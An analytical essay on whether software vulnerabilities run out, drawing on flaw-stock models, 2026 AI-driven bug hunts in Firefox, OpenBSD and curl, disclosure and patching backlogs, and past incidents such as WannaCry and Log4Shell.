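Spring uses "dense" to mean that there is always another vulnerability to find. In mathematics, an ordered set is dense if there is always another element between any two. Fractions are dense and whole numbers aren't, although there are infinitely many of both. Spring doesn't use this meaning because vulnerabilities have no natural order. His usage also differs from the everyday meaning, many things in a small space, because a program could have an endless supply of flaws that each take ten years to find.

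Turing's and Rice's results show that no checker works for every program, but they don't imply that every program has more flaws. Someone may still be able to prove a particular program correct. This is easy for a program that prints one fixed word and stops, and harder but possible for many useful programs. Spring accepts that a checker can exist for a specific program and input, but argues that this doesn't scale.

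A program can have a huge number of states without any of them being vulnerable. For example, adding two 64-bit numbers has about $10^{38}$ possible inputs, but a short proof can cover them all. Spring also mistakenly treats "undecidable" as if it meant "uncountable". All possible programs can be put in a numbered list, so any collection of them is countable, even if no program can decide which programs belong to it.

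The operating-system kernel seL4 is a good test for estimates of undiscovered vulnerabilities. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and decides what other programs may do. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, that code has no undiscovered errors of several common kinds, including buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory).

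Spring could correctly answer that seL4 has to work with unverified hardware and programs, and that a correct implementation of a bad design is still vulnerable. The Spectre attacks of 2018, which steal secrets by exploiting how processors guess which instructions to run next, lay outside the original proof's assumptions. The proof also took a lot of work, about 20 person-years including the tools, and Windows NT 4.0 has more than 1,800 times as much code as seL4.

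Spring himself describes practical successes, such as a verified component that Microsoft uses to handle network traffic in Windows. His advice to defenders is sensible for ordinary software because it is large and expensive to verify. Undecidability doesn't make the flaws unlimited. He also leaves open whether defenders can make the next flaw cost more to find than it is worth to an attacker. That wouldn't require removing every flaw.

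### New flaws and old ones

Software also keeps changing, so even a finite number of flaws may never run out. Suppose developers add $a$ new flaws a year, and defenders find and fix a fraction $r$ of the stock each year. If $S_t$ is the stock in year $t$, then

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + a - rS_t$$

The stock stops changing when removals equal additions, at $S = a/r$. With $a = 50$ new flaws a year, it settles at 500 if $r = 10\%$ of the stock is removed each year, and at 100 if $r = 50\%$.

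In both cases defenders fix 50 flaws a year, so we can't infer from the yearly number of fixes whether the program has 100 flaws or 500. The number is informative mainly when something changes, such as the removal rate. If that rate rises from 10% to 50%, fixes jump to 250 in the first year, then fall to 150, 100 and 75 as fewer flaws remain. A sudden increase in reports, such as the one from AI searches in 2026, may therefore mean that software is becoming safer.

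The model treats all flaws alike, which obscures Schneier's distinction. Suppose 45 of the 50 new flaws each year are easy and 5 are hard, and defenders remove half of the easy flaws and 1% of the hard ones annually. The stock settles at 90 easy flaws and 500 hard ones. If defenders start removing 90% of the easy flaws each year, the total falls by only about 7%, from 590 to 550, but the number available to an attacker who can find only easy flaws falls by about 44%, from 90 to 50.

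If code is left unchanged, $a$ should be close to zero and the code should become safer with age. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006), using 15 releases of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Code unchanged since the first release studied made up 61% of the final version, and flaws already present in that first release made up 62% of those reported. Reports of these older flaws became less frequent, but only slowly, and the flaws' median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

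In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues found that new releases often have a quiet period before the first vulnerability is reported. They studied 700 releases of 38 popular software packages and compared the time from release to the first reported vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first gap was longer in 62% of releases, and the median ratio between the gaps was 1.54. Ordinary bugs, by contrast, usually turn up fastest just after release. Clark and colleagues call this quiet period the "honeymoon effect" and attribute it to attackers needing time to learn a new system. Reusing old code shortened the honeymoon, presumably because attackers already knew that code.

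The effect is moderate. If flaws turned up at random at a constant rate, the first gap would be longer in about half of releases, compared with the 62% observed. The evidence is also weaker because many of the releases share code. Still, it counts against the idea that discoveries depend only on how many flaws are left. A new release can go months without a reported vulnerability because nobody has learned how to attack it yet.

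Yearly CVE totals have the same weakness. Rescorla reports that one public index added 1,307 vulnerabilities in 2002. The CVE programme published about 40,000 in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025, roughly 37 times the 2002 figure. There is far more software now than in 2002, but there are also bounty programmes, better automated tools and many more organisations that can issue CVE identifiers.

Record-keeping can change the totals too. In Rescorla's data, a spike at the end of 1999 probably came from database staff clearing a backlog. In 2024, Linux kernel developers began issuing their own CVE identifiers, and as a precaution they assign one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. This policy added thousands of entries to the yearly total but did not change the number of flaws in Linux.

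## What AI searches found in Firefox, OpenBSD and curl in 2026

Mozilla's CVE policy makes flaws in its Firefox browser look few, unlike Linux's policy, which makes its flaws look numerous. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 security bugs that an AI model had found in Firefox, but they appeared in the CVE list under only three entries.

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. It calls this effort Project Glasswing. The model's searches are more informative than yearly CVE totals because, for some of them, Anthropic published the number of runs, the cost and the share of findings that outside experts confirmed. Anthropic sells the model, so the findings that other people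 checked deserve the most weight.

### How Anthropic searched

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and asking the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. It repeated this until it either produced a bug report with a demonstration or concluded that it had nothing to report.

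The researchers ran many copies of the model in parallel and told each one to concentrate on a different file, so that they wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. The model had already rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and the search started with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet would get a 5. Finally, another copy of the model read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and important, which removed problems that would affect hardly anyone.

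This set-up shares two of the features that make simulators easy to exploit. A failed run wastes only computing time, and for some kinds of flaw a program can check automatically whether a run has succeeded. The researchers concentrated on memory errors partly for that reason, since a standard tool detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. An attacker can search in the same way with a copy of the program, which anyone can get if the software is open source. But if an attacker were probing a bank's live servers, the bank could see the failed attempts.

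Anthropic also compared its models on about 1,000 open-source projects, running each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five categories and one crash in a more serious category. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two mildest categories and a handful in the next two. In ten fully patched programs, it gained complete control over what the program did next. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes per run even though both models were tested on the same code, with the same density of flaws.

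### OpenBSD and a thousand other projects

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. Ozment and Schechter had earlier found that reports of old flaws in it declined only slowly. Carlini and colleagues ran their search on it about 1,000 times for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious bug they found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It came from small mistakes that were normally harmless but could combine under conditions that ordinary network traffic never produces.

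The runs also produced several dozen other findings. If that means about 40, they produced one finding per 25 runs, at up to $500 each. The run that found the crash bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. Anyone looking for a bug that severe should have expected to pay for roughly the whole search.

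The costs were similar for FFmpeg, a widely used library for handling video. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities, including a 16-year-old bug. Fuzzers had fed FFmpeg millions of generated videos without finding it. Triggering it takes a frame with 65,536 separate sections, and a normal frame has only a handful, so random changes to ordinary videos would be very unlikely to trigger it. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the bug critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

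Anthropic then scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

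If reviewers confirmed the remaining high and critical reports at the same rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity, or almost four per project. This estimate could be too high because, in April at least, Anthropic was sending the most severe bugs to its reviewers first, so the flaws they checked may not be typical of the rest. Anthropic's early figures on severity also now look optimistic. In April, contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports, but in the larger sample, only 69% of the real flaws kept a rating of high or critical. The reviewers' percentages don't cover the other 16,817 reports, which the model had rated medium or low.

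The number of reports had grown to 37,966 by 2 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public register. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that 1,654 of those (22.5%) were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. He questions how Anthropic's claimed true-positive rate of 94.2% accounts for the duplicates and withdrawals. A duplicate can still describe a real flaw, so the rate might be accurate, but counting duplicates overstates the number of different flaws. The 22.5% is also not a rediscovery rate, because two copies of the same model may have found the same bug.

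About 50 companies in Project Glasswing also searched their own software and found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities in about the first month, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Without the amount of code searched or the number of runs, we can't calculate a flaw density or a search yield from these totals.

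### Firefox

Anthropic first searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 bugs, all of them real, of which 22 counted as vulnerabilities. Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, running it first with Opus 4.6 and later with Mythos Preview, which found the 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

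The increase from 22 to 271 is about twelvefold, but only some of it is due to the better model. Mozilla says it also greatly improved how it directed the models and filtered their output, and it ran many searches in parallel. Without the number of runs, we can't tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic's test on 7,000 starting points is a better comparison of the models themselves.

The 271 bugs received only three CVE entries because Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff into "rollup" entries that each cover many bugs, while a bug reported by an outsider normally gets its own entry. The three rollups for Firefox 150 covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Their total of 316 is higher than 271 because it includes bugs that Mozilla's staff found by fuzzing, by reading code and with other AI models. If outsiders had reported the same 271 bugs one at a time, the bugs could have received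 271 entries.

If Firefox has 20 million lines of code, an assumed round number that should be the right order of magnitude, the 271 bugs amount to about 0.014 per thousand lines. That is slightly more than the density of all the known vulnerabilities in Windows NT 4.0 in 2005. The Firefox figure includes only the bugs that one model found for one release, and professionals had already been attacking and repairing the browser for two decades.

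Most of the 271 flaws would not, on their own, have let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla rates a memory error as high severity if it causes certain kinds of crash, without checking whether anyone could build a working attack from it. Firefox also runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Some of the flaws the AI found let an attacker escape the sandbox only if they already control the process inside it.

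Mozilla also learned from the searches that failed. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering shared objects that privileged code relied on. Mozilla had responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately, which also blocked versions of the attack that nobody had discovered yet. In its logs, Mozilla saw that the AI had tried this route many times without success.

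### Repeated searches of curl

Curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. It is a good test of whether flaws run out because many people have repeatedly searched the same small program for them, and its developers judge every report and publish the results.

In May 2026 curl had 176,000 non-blank lines of code and had been through years of fuzzing and several paid audits. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Someone with access to Mythos Preview then used it to scan the code and sent the results to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Of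 the other four, three were limitations that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was particularly better at finding flaws than earlier tools, although he considers all the modern AI tools much better than traditional code analysers. His result is a useful check on Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't show how good Mythos is compared with the earlier tools because, as he acknowledges, they had already found the easier bugs. One of his readers suggested a fairer comparison, running Mythos on an older version of curl, but Stenberg left that to others.

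The next release, in late June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities. The previous record for one release was 11, set in 2016 after an audit, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek*. AISLE says that Stenberg's post about Mythos prompted a wave of research. It claims to have found six of the 18 itself, and credits three to the next most successful AI company and one each to researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Other searchers therefore found at least 17 flaws in curl beyond the single minor one found by the well-publicised Mythos search.

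The series continued through the autumn. The figures come from Stenberg's release notes, including those collected in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. The running total covers curl's whole history.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 8.21.0 | May | | 188 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 | 206 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 9 | 215 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 | 239 |

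The drop to nine in September may not be the start of a decline, because the curl team had refused vulnerability reports throughout July so that its members could rest. Stenberg had planned the next release for the end of October but brought it forward because of one serious flaw. A week before the release, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 fixes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and the finished version had 24 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl 8.23.0*). Two days after the release, the team had confirmed another five vulnerabilities, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly newsletter that the wave of reports was clearly not over.

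By November the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, in a program that had grown to 185,000 lines. That is 0.44 per thousand lines in less than a year, about 30 times the estimate for the 271 Firefox bugs. But curl is probably not more dangerous than Firefox, because only one of the 51 flaws fixed in the three releases was of high severity. That is about 0.005 high-severity flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.009 for the 180 in Firefox. The curl team and Mozilla also define "high" differently, so neither comparison shows which program is safer.

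The same flaw can get different ratings. The oldest of June's 18 flaws had been in curl since March 2001. In some circumstances, it let an application that had changed its credentials reuse an existing connection. Curl's developers rated the flaw low (OSV, *CURL-CVE-2026-8932*), but Red Hat rated it important (*CVE-2026-8932*). Red Hat distributes Linux to businesses, and more of its customers may depend on the affected feature.

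The dispute over what counts as a vulnerability sharpened in November. At the curl team's request, Anthropic had begun scanning the program with OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, and its first report listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not even bugs, and one as completely wrong, because the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

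Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, close to the 90.6% that reviewers found valid in Anthropic's survey of open-source projects. But only 11% described what curl's developers consider a vulnerability, partly because the developers had recently raised the standard for a low-severity flaw. That change also makes later figures in the curl series hard to compare with earlier ones, because the November total would have been higher under the old rules.

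### Whether the flaws are running out

Mozilla has claimed that software defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. The first claim is hard to dispute for any single version of Firefox, but the second is much stronger. For testing the second claim, curl is a good choice because it is about a hundredth of Firefox's assumed size and has been examined unusually well.

For a short time in August, AI tools seemed to have run out of vulnerabilities to find in curl. Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* quotes a post from 24 August in which Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Only three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. Within days AISLE had found six more. AISLE sells a competing product and has an interest in advertising this, but the nine fixes in the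 September release match its account, and Stenberg credits the company with 35 curl vulnerabilities in total, more than anyone else has found.

The serious flaw in October's release is even stronger evidence against relying on an empty list. Luna Tong at Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September, three weeks after Stenberg's post. A malicious server could use it to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, although Stenberg thinks a real attack would usually just crash the program. According to Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2*, the flaw affected every version from 8.12.0 (early 2025) onwards. It was therefore in the code in May, when the Mythos scan covered the relevant part of the program and reported no memory errors, and in August, when Mythos and Codex Security found nothing.

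Böhme's warning about fuzzers therefore applies to AI models too. An empty list of flaws means only that one searcher, used in one way, has stopped finding anything. That is still useful to know, because attackers with the same tool and skill will probably also find little, but a defender can't know what tools an attacker has.

The number of ordinary bug fixes hasn't fallen either. In April, Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) found no sign of a decline, though it noted that the rate might rise before falling. The rate has since risen. Curl's developers fixed 302 bugs in the 70 days before the September release, or 4.3 a day, and 281 in the 42 days before October's, or 6.7 a day. In November they fixed a little over 200 in just over three weeks, about 9 a day. The July holiday lowered the first rate, and bugs have become easier to find, so the trend doesn't show how many are left.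 It does rule out that AI tools had removed nearly all of curl's bugs by the autumn.

The more serious and obvious flaws show signs of running out. Curl has published only three high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, despite all the searching. According to Xakep's *В curl исправили уязвимость 25-летней давности* (2026), AISLE's analysts say that researchers found the simple vulnerabilities long ago and now have to look in old protocols and rarely used code. The stock model with easy and hard flaws predicts this pattern.

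The supply of trivial flaws in curl may be close to endless. An application can combine curl's options and protocols in what Stenberg calls an "almost infinite number" of ways, and AI models keep trying combinations that no real application would use. If every surprising result counts as a vulnerability, nobody will ever find them all. Curl's developers can't simply ignore minor flaws, because another organisation in the CVE system can issue an identifier if they refuse. Whether curl's vulnerabilities can run out depends partly on which flaws its developers count as vulnerabilities, and they have been changing that standard.

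New code can also introduce flaws. Curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, and the serious flaw reported in September was less than two years old. Some researchers now use AI to check each published fix for mistakes, which uncovers more flaws.

Firefox's bug counts don't yet confirm Mozilla's claim. Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs a month during 2025, between 60 and 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. In the stock model, this jump is a good sign if monthly fixes then fall while Mozilla searches just as hard. If they stay high, the better tool has probably made a very large supply of flaws findable. In May Mozilla wrote that it still had bugs left to find. It also planned to scan each change before adding it to Firefox, which should reduce the number of new flaws and make its claim more likely to come true.

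Anthropic has since argued against relying on this kind of search, because finding vulnerabilities one at a time scales poorly and never guarantees security. Its study, described in TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, recommends reducing the code that outsiders can reach, which protects against undiscovered flaws in that code as well as known ones. Curl's developers have done a version of this by dropping support for an old file-sharing protocol, and they plan to remove several other features. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, Anthropic found 4,500 lines of experimental code that strangers could reach even though the feature was off by default. OpenSSH's developers changed this in version 10.6, which put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in.

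## Why known software flaws stay open

A known flaw stays open on a system until somebody confirms it, writes a fix and releases it, and whoever runs the system installs the fix.

Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site could look genuine. Anthropic says that its staff or an outside security firm reproduces a flaw like this, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The software's developers then have to agree that the flaw is real, find a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release a new version. WolfSSL's developers had released a fixed version by late May 2026.

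But wolfSSL is only a component. A company that uses it in a router has to put the new version into its own software, test it and issue an update, which the router's owner then has to install. The router remains vulnerable until then, and wolfSSL's developers can't control when that happens.

### Waiting for a patch

By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. As Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, points out, "disclosed" here means reported to the maintainers (the people who look after a project), not made public. Anthropic (2026) gives newer figures, for 2 November:

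| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws, which were spread over 680 projects.

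In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing the details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Many maintainers were already so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

By 2 November, every report from the May total was more than five months old, so the 90-day window can no longer be the main reason those flaws stay open. Even if all 629 known patches were for those 1,596 flaws, 61% of the flaws would have no known patch. The true share could be higher, because some of the patches must be for later reports. It could also be lower, because Anthropic has since found that many of its reports were duplicates and has stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

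Outsiders can't easily check how many patches Anthropic is missing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data", criticised the company for withholding details, and doubted that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic doesn't name the affected project or the type of bug until a finding's disclosure window closes. Before then, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding. Once it has sent the report, it also publishes the finding's status, discovery date and severity ratings. People can later use the fingerprint to confirm that the company hasn't changed its account, but they can't use it to check the ratings now.

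Some of the unpatched flaws may not need urgent attention. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Anthropic's definition of a valid finding also includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because outsiders can't normally reach the code.

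Most of the more serious flaws were also unpatched. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic wrote that such a flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched, which include the slowest cases.

In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes an overload of security reports at curl. The project was getting more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each report, he checks the claim, judges how much it matters, writes a patch, works out when the flaw entered the code, writes a public advisory, and discusses all this with the person who reported it and curl's security team. He had worked about 50 hours a week for years, was now working more than ever, and thought he might soon have to cut back.

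The reports had also become much better. That probably increased the workload, since a team can close a false report after the first step but has to take a real one through every step. If a team can finish six reports a week and eight arrive, its backlog grows by about 100 a year, and finding flaws faster makes it grow faster. Curl runs in perhaps 30 billion installations, but Stenberg doesn't expect the companies that depend on it to pay for many more developers.

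Anthropic tries to limit the burden on maintainers. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings, and it includes a possible patch when its tools produce one. But a slower pace leaves more flaws waiting at Anthropic, which in May had another 827 confirmed high or critical flaws to report. Maintainers sometimes patch a flaw before Anthropic reports it, and Garrity found 18 such cases.

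Companies that repair their own code can move faster than open-source projects. Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that open-source fixes are slower largely because they usually depend on volunteers and have to be coordinated with outsiders. A paid team can also prioritize repairs over new features.

### Waiting for installation

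Anthropic's 629 patches are fixes that maintainers have released, and people may not have installed them. Installation can take much longer than writing the fix, and a simple model shows how the delay works. Suppose a share $f$ of the affected machines never gets the patch, and the number of other machines still waiting halves every $h$ days. The share still open after $t$ days is

$$S(t) = f + (1-f)\,2^{-t/h}$$

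With $f = 5\%$ and $h = 30$, 5% are never patched, and the unpatched share of the other 95% halves every 30 days. After 90 days, an eighth of that 95% is still open, or about 12% of the total. Adding the 5% that are never patched gives about 17%.

The best measurements cover flaws that attackers are known to have used, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes in a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. Qualys, a company that scans its customers' machines for flaws, followed critical ones from the catalogue in more than 10,000 organisations. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the share of affected machines still open in 2025, counting from the day CISA listed the flaw:

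| Days | Example model ($f$ = 5%, $h$ = 30) | Measured by Qualys | Fitted model ($f$ = 11.5%, $h$ = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85.2% | 85% |
| 7 | 86% | 63.0% | 61% |
| 21 | 63% | 33.1% | 33% |
| 90 | 17% | 11.9% | 12% |

The fitted model starts with 85.2% unpatched because some organisations had patched before the listing. Compared with the example, real organisations patched most machines faster but left a larger share unpatched. Fitting two numbers to three later measurements is a weak test of the model, and some of the 11.5% counted as permanently unpatched may only be very slow to patch. Still, about 15% of the systems affected by one flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, remained unpatched a year after the flaw became public.

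Patching faster does little about the forgotten servers and old laptops that an organisation's normal process misses. If the half-life fell from 12 days to 6, the share open after a week would drop from 61% to 44%, but the share open after 90 days would stay at around 12%. To reduce that 12%, the organisation has to find the missed machines.

Verizon's newest annual report on data breaches covers November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

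Qualys supplied data for Verizon's report, yet the figures of 26% fully fixed and 12% still open seem far apart. This is probably because "fully" fixed means that an organisation has patched every affected machine. If each machine has an 88.1% chance of being patched, an organisation with ten affected machines has only a 28% chance of having patched all ten (assuming the chances are independent, which they aren't quite). For the same reason, the median time to fix a flaw will be much shorter for individual machines than for whole organisations. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it, and that figure seems to count machines.

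Abbasi, who works at Qualys, argues that defenders are working as fast as ever but have far more to do. The number of cases in the data, each a single flaw on a single machine, rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025. This exaggerates the pressure on any one team, because the data also grew to cover more organisations, each with its own staff. The median organisation's workload is a better measure. It grew by 50% in a year, according to Verizon's report (quoted in Eclypsium, 2026), which is still a large increase for a team of the same size.

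Verizon's analysts suggest that there may be a natural limit to how fast organisations can fix known flaws. In a passage quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026), they say that the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week after detection. Qualys, which sells automated repair, concludes that companies need it. The evidence is consistent with a limit on what people can do by hand, but Qualys's customers may not be typical, since organisations that pay for scanning probably patch faster than those that don't.

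They also seem to prioritise the flaws in CISA's catalogue over others. Tenable's *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability*, an undated analysis of flaws in general, found that 73% were still open after 30 days and about 54% after 120. Tenable left out cases that nobody ever fixed, so the real figures would be higher. In 2019 the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security found that organisations of all sizes typically closed only about a tenth of their open vulnerabilities each month.

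### WannaCry and Log4Shell

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began spreading between Windows computers, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. It copied itself from machine to machine through a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network, without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. Microsoft had released a patch for that flaw 59 days earlier, on 14 March, but WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

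In the example model, 29% of machines would still be unpatched on the 59th day, compared with 14% in the fitted model. Either share of the world's Windows computers is enough for a worm to spread, because it tries every machine it can reach and failing on a patched one doesn't stop it from trying others.

Most of the machines WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, and their owners could have installed Microsoft's patch in March. People often blame the outbreak on Windows XP, for which Microsoft issued no public patch until the day after the attack began. The outbreak slowed because a security researcher registered an internet address that WannaCry tried to contact before encrypting anything, and the program stopped if it got a reply. Registering the address protected many machines from WannaCry but left the flaw open on all of them.

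Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was harder to repair because many owners didn't know they had it. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. If an attacker could get a program to record a specially written line of text, for example by typing it into the username field of a login form, Log4j could fetch the attacker's code and run it. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of products, sometimes inside another component, so a company could be running it without having chosen to install it. Each product's maker had to issue its own update. The first official fix was also incomplete, so administrators who had installed it right away had to patch again within days.

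In 2022 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would stay in use for a decade or longer, which still looks plausible. The software company Sonatype counted about 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025, of which roughly 40 million, or 13%, were versions with the flaw. Automated systems download the same component repeatedly, so 40 million downloads does not mean 40 million vulnerable systems, but people were still building new software with a flaw that had been fixed four years earlier.

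Nobody has a reliable count of the systems still exposed to either flaw. An internet scan misses machines behind a company's firewall, and it often doesn't reveal which components a program contains. Across CISA's whole catalogue, Abbasi estimates that 9% of the cases in Qualys's 2025 data, about 47 million, had no prospect of being fixed soon.

### Attackers who arrive before the patch

Attackers have also begun exploiting flaws sooner. Google's security researchers found that the mean time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. They estimate −7 days for 2025, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

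The mean may make the typical case look worse than it is. Suppose attackers begin using ten flaws ten days after their patches come out, and an eleventh flaw 182 days before its patch. The mean is about −7 days, although defenders had ten days to patch ten of the eleven flaws. The real mean also covers only flaws that attackers used, and they never use most published flaws.

Qualys examined 52 exploited flaws individually. Attackers had used 26 of them before they were public and another three on the day they became public. Even a defender who installed every patch within an hour would have been exposed to those 26 for a while. For 88% of the 52, the average organisation took longer to patch the flaw than attackers took to start exploiting it. Qualys chose flaws with complete records, which favours famous ones, so the 88% shouldn't be applied to exploited flaws in general.

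Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which instructions changed, and work out what input would trigger the flaw in the old one. This is easier for open-source software, because the corrected source code is often public before the new version is released. The resulting attack works against everyone who hasn't updated. For example, at least two groups used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents within companies, before the patches came out in late July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

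Keeping patches secret wouldn't solve this, because the groups that already knew about the flaw would keep using it. Whether the trade in Rescorla's model is worthwhile depends on how quickly people install the patch. Verizon claims in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. If that is right, the trade gets worse for anyone who patches by hand. Of the breaches Verizon studied, 31% began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% the year before.

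The US government has responded by ranking flaws more strictly. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them postpone the others. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*. For the most dangerous flaws, agencies have three days and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA directive highlights risk based vulnerability management*. They need to check because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The three-day deadline is ambitious, since the organisations in Qualys's data still hadn't fixed 63% of affected machines after a week.

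### Automatic updates and neglected devices

Web browsers show that it is technically possible to close known flaws quickly. Firefox normally downloads updates in the background and installs them when the user restarts it, so nobody has to read an advisory or schedule the work. Mozilla also has paid staff to write the fixes. It rated 14 of the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox as high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in the whole of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). In a single later release, Mozilla fixed the 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Maintainers of 680 open-source projects took about half a year to produce little more than twice that number of known patches.

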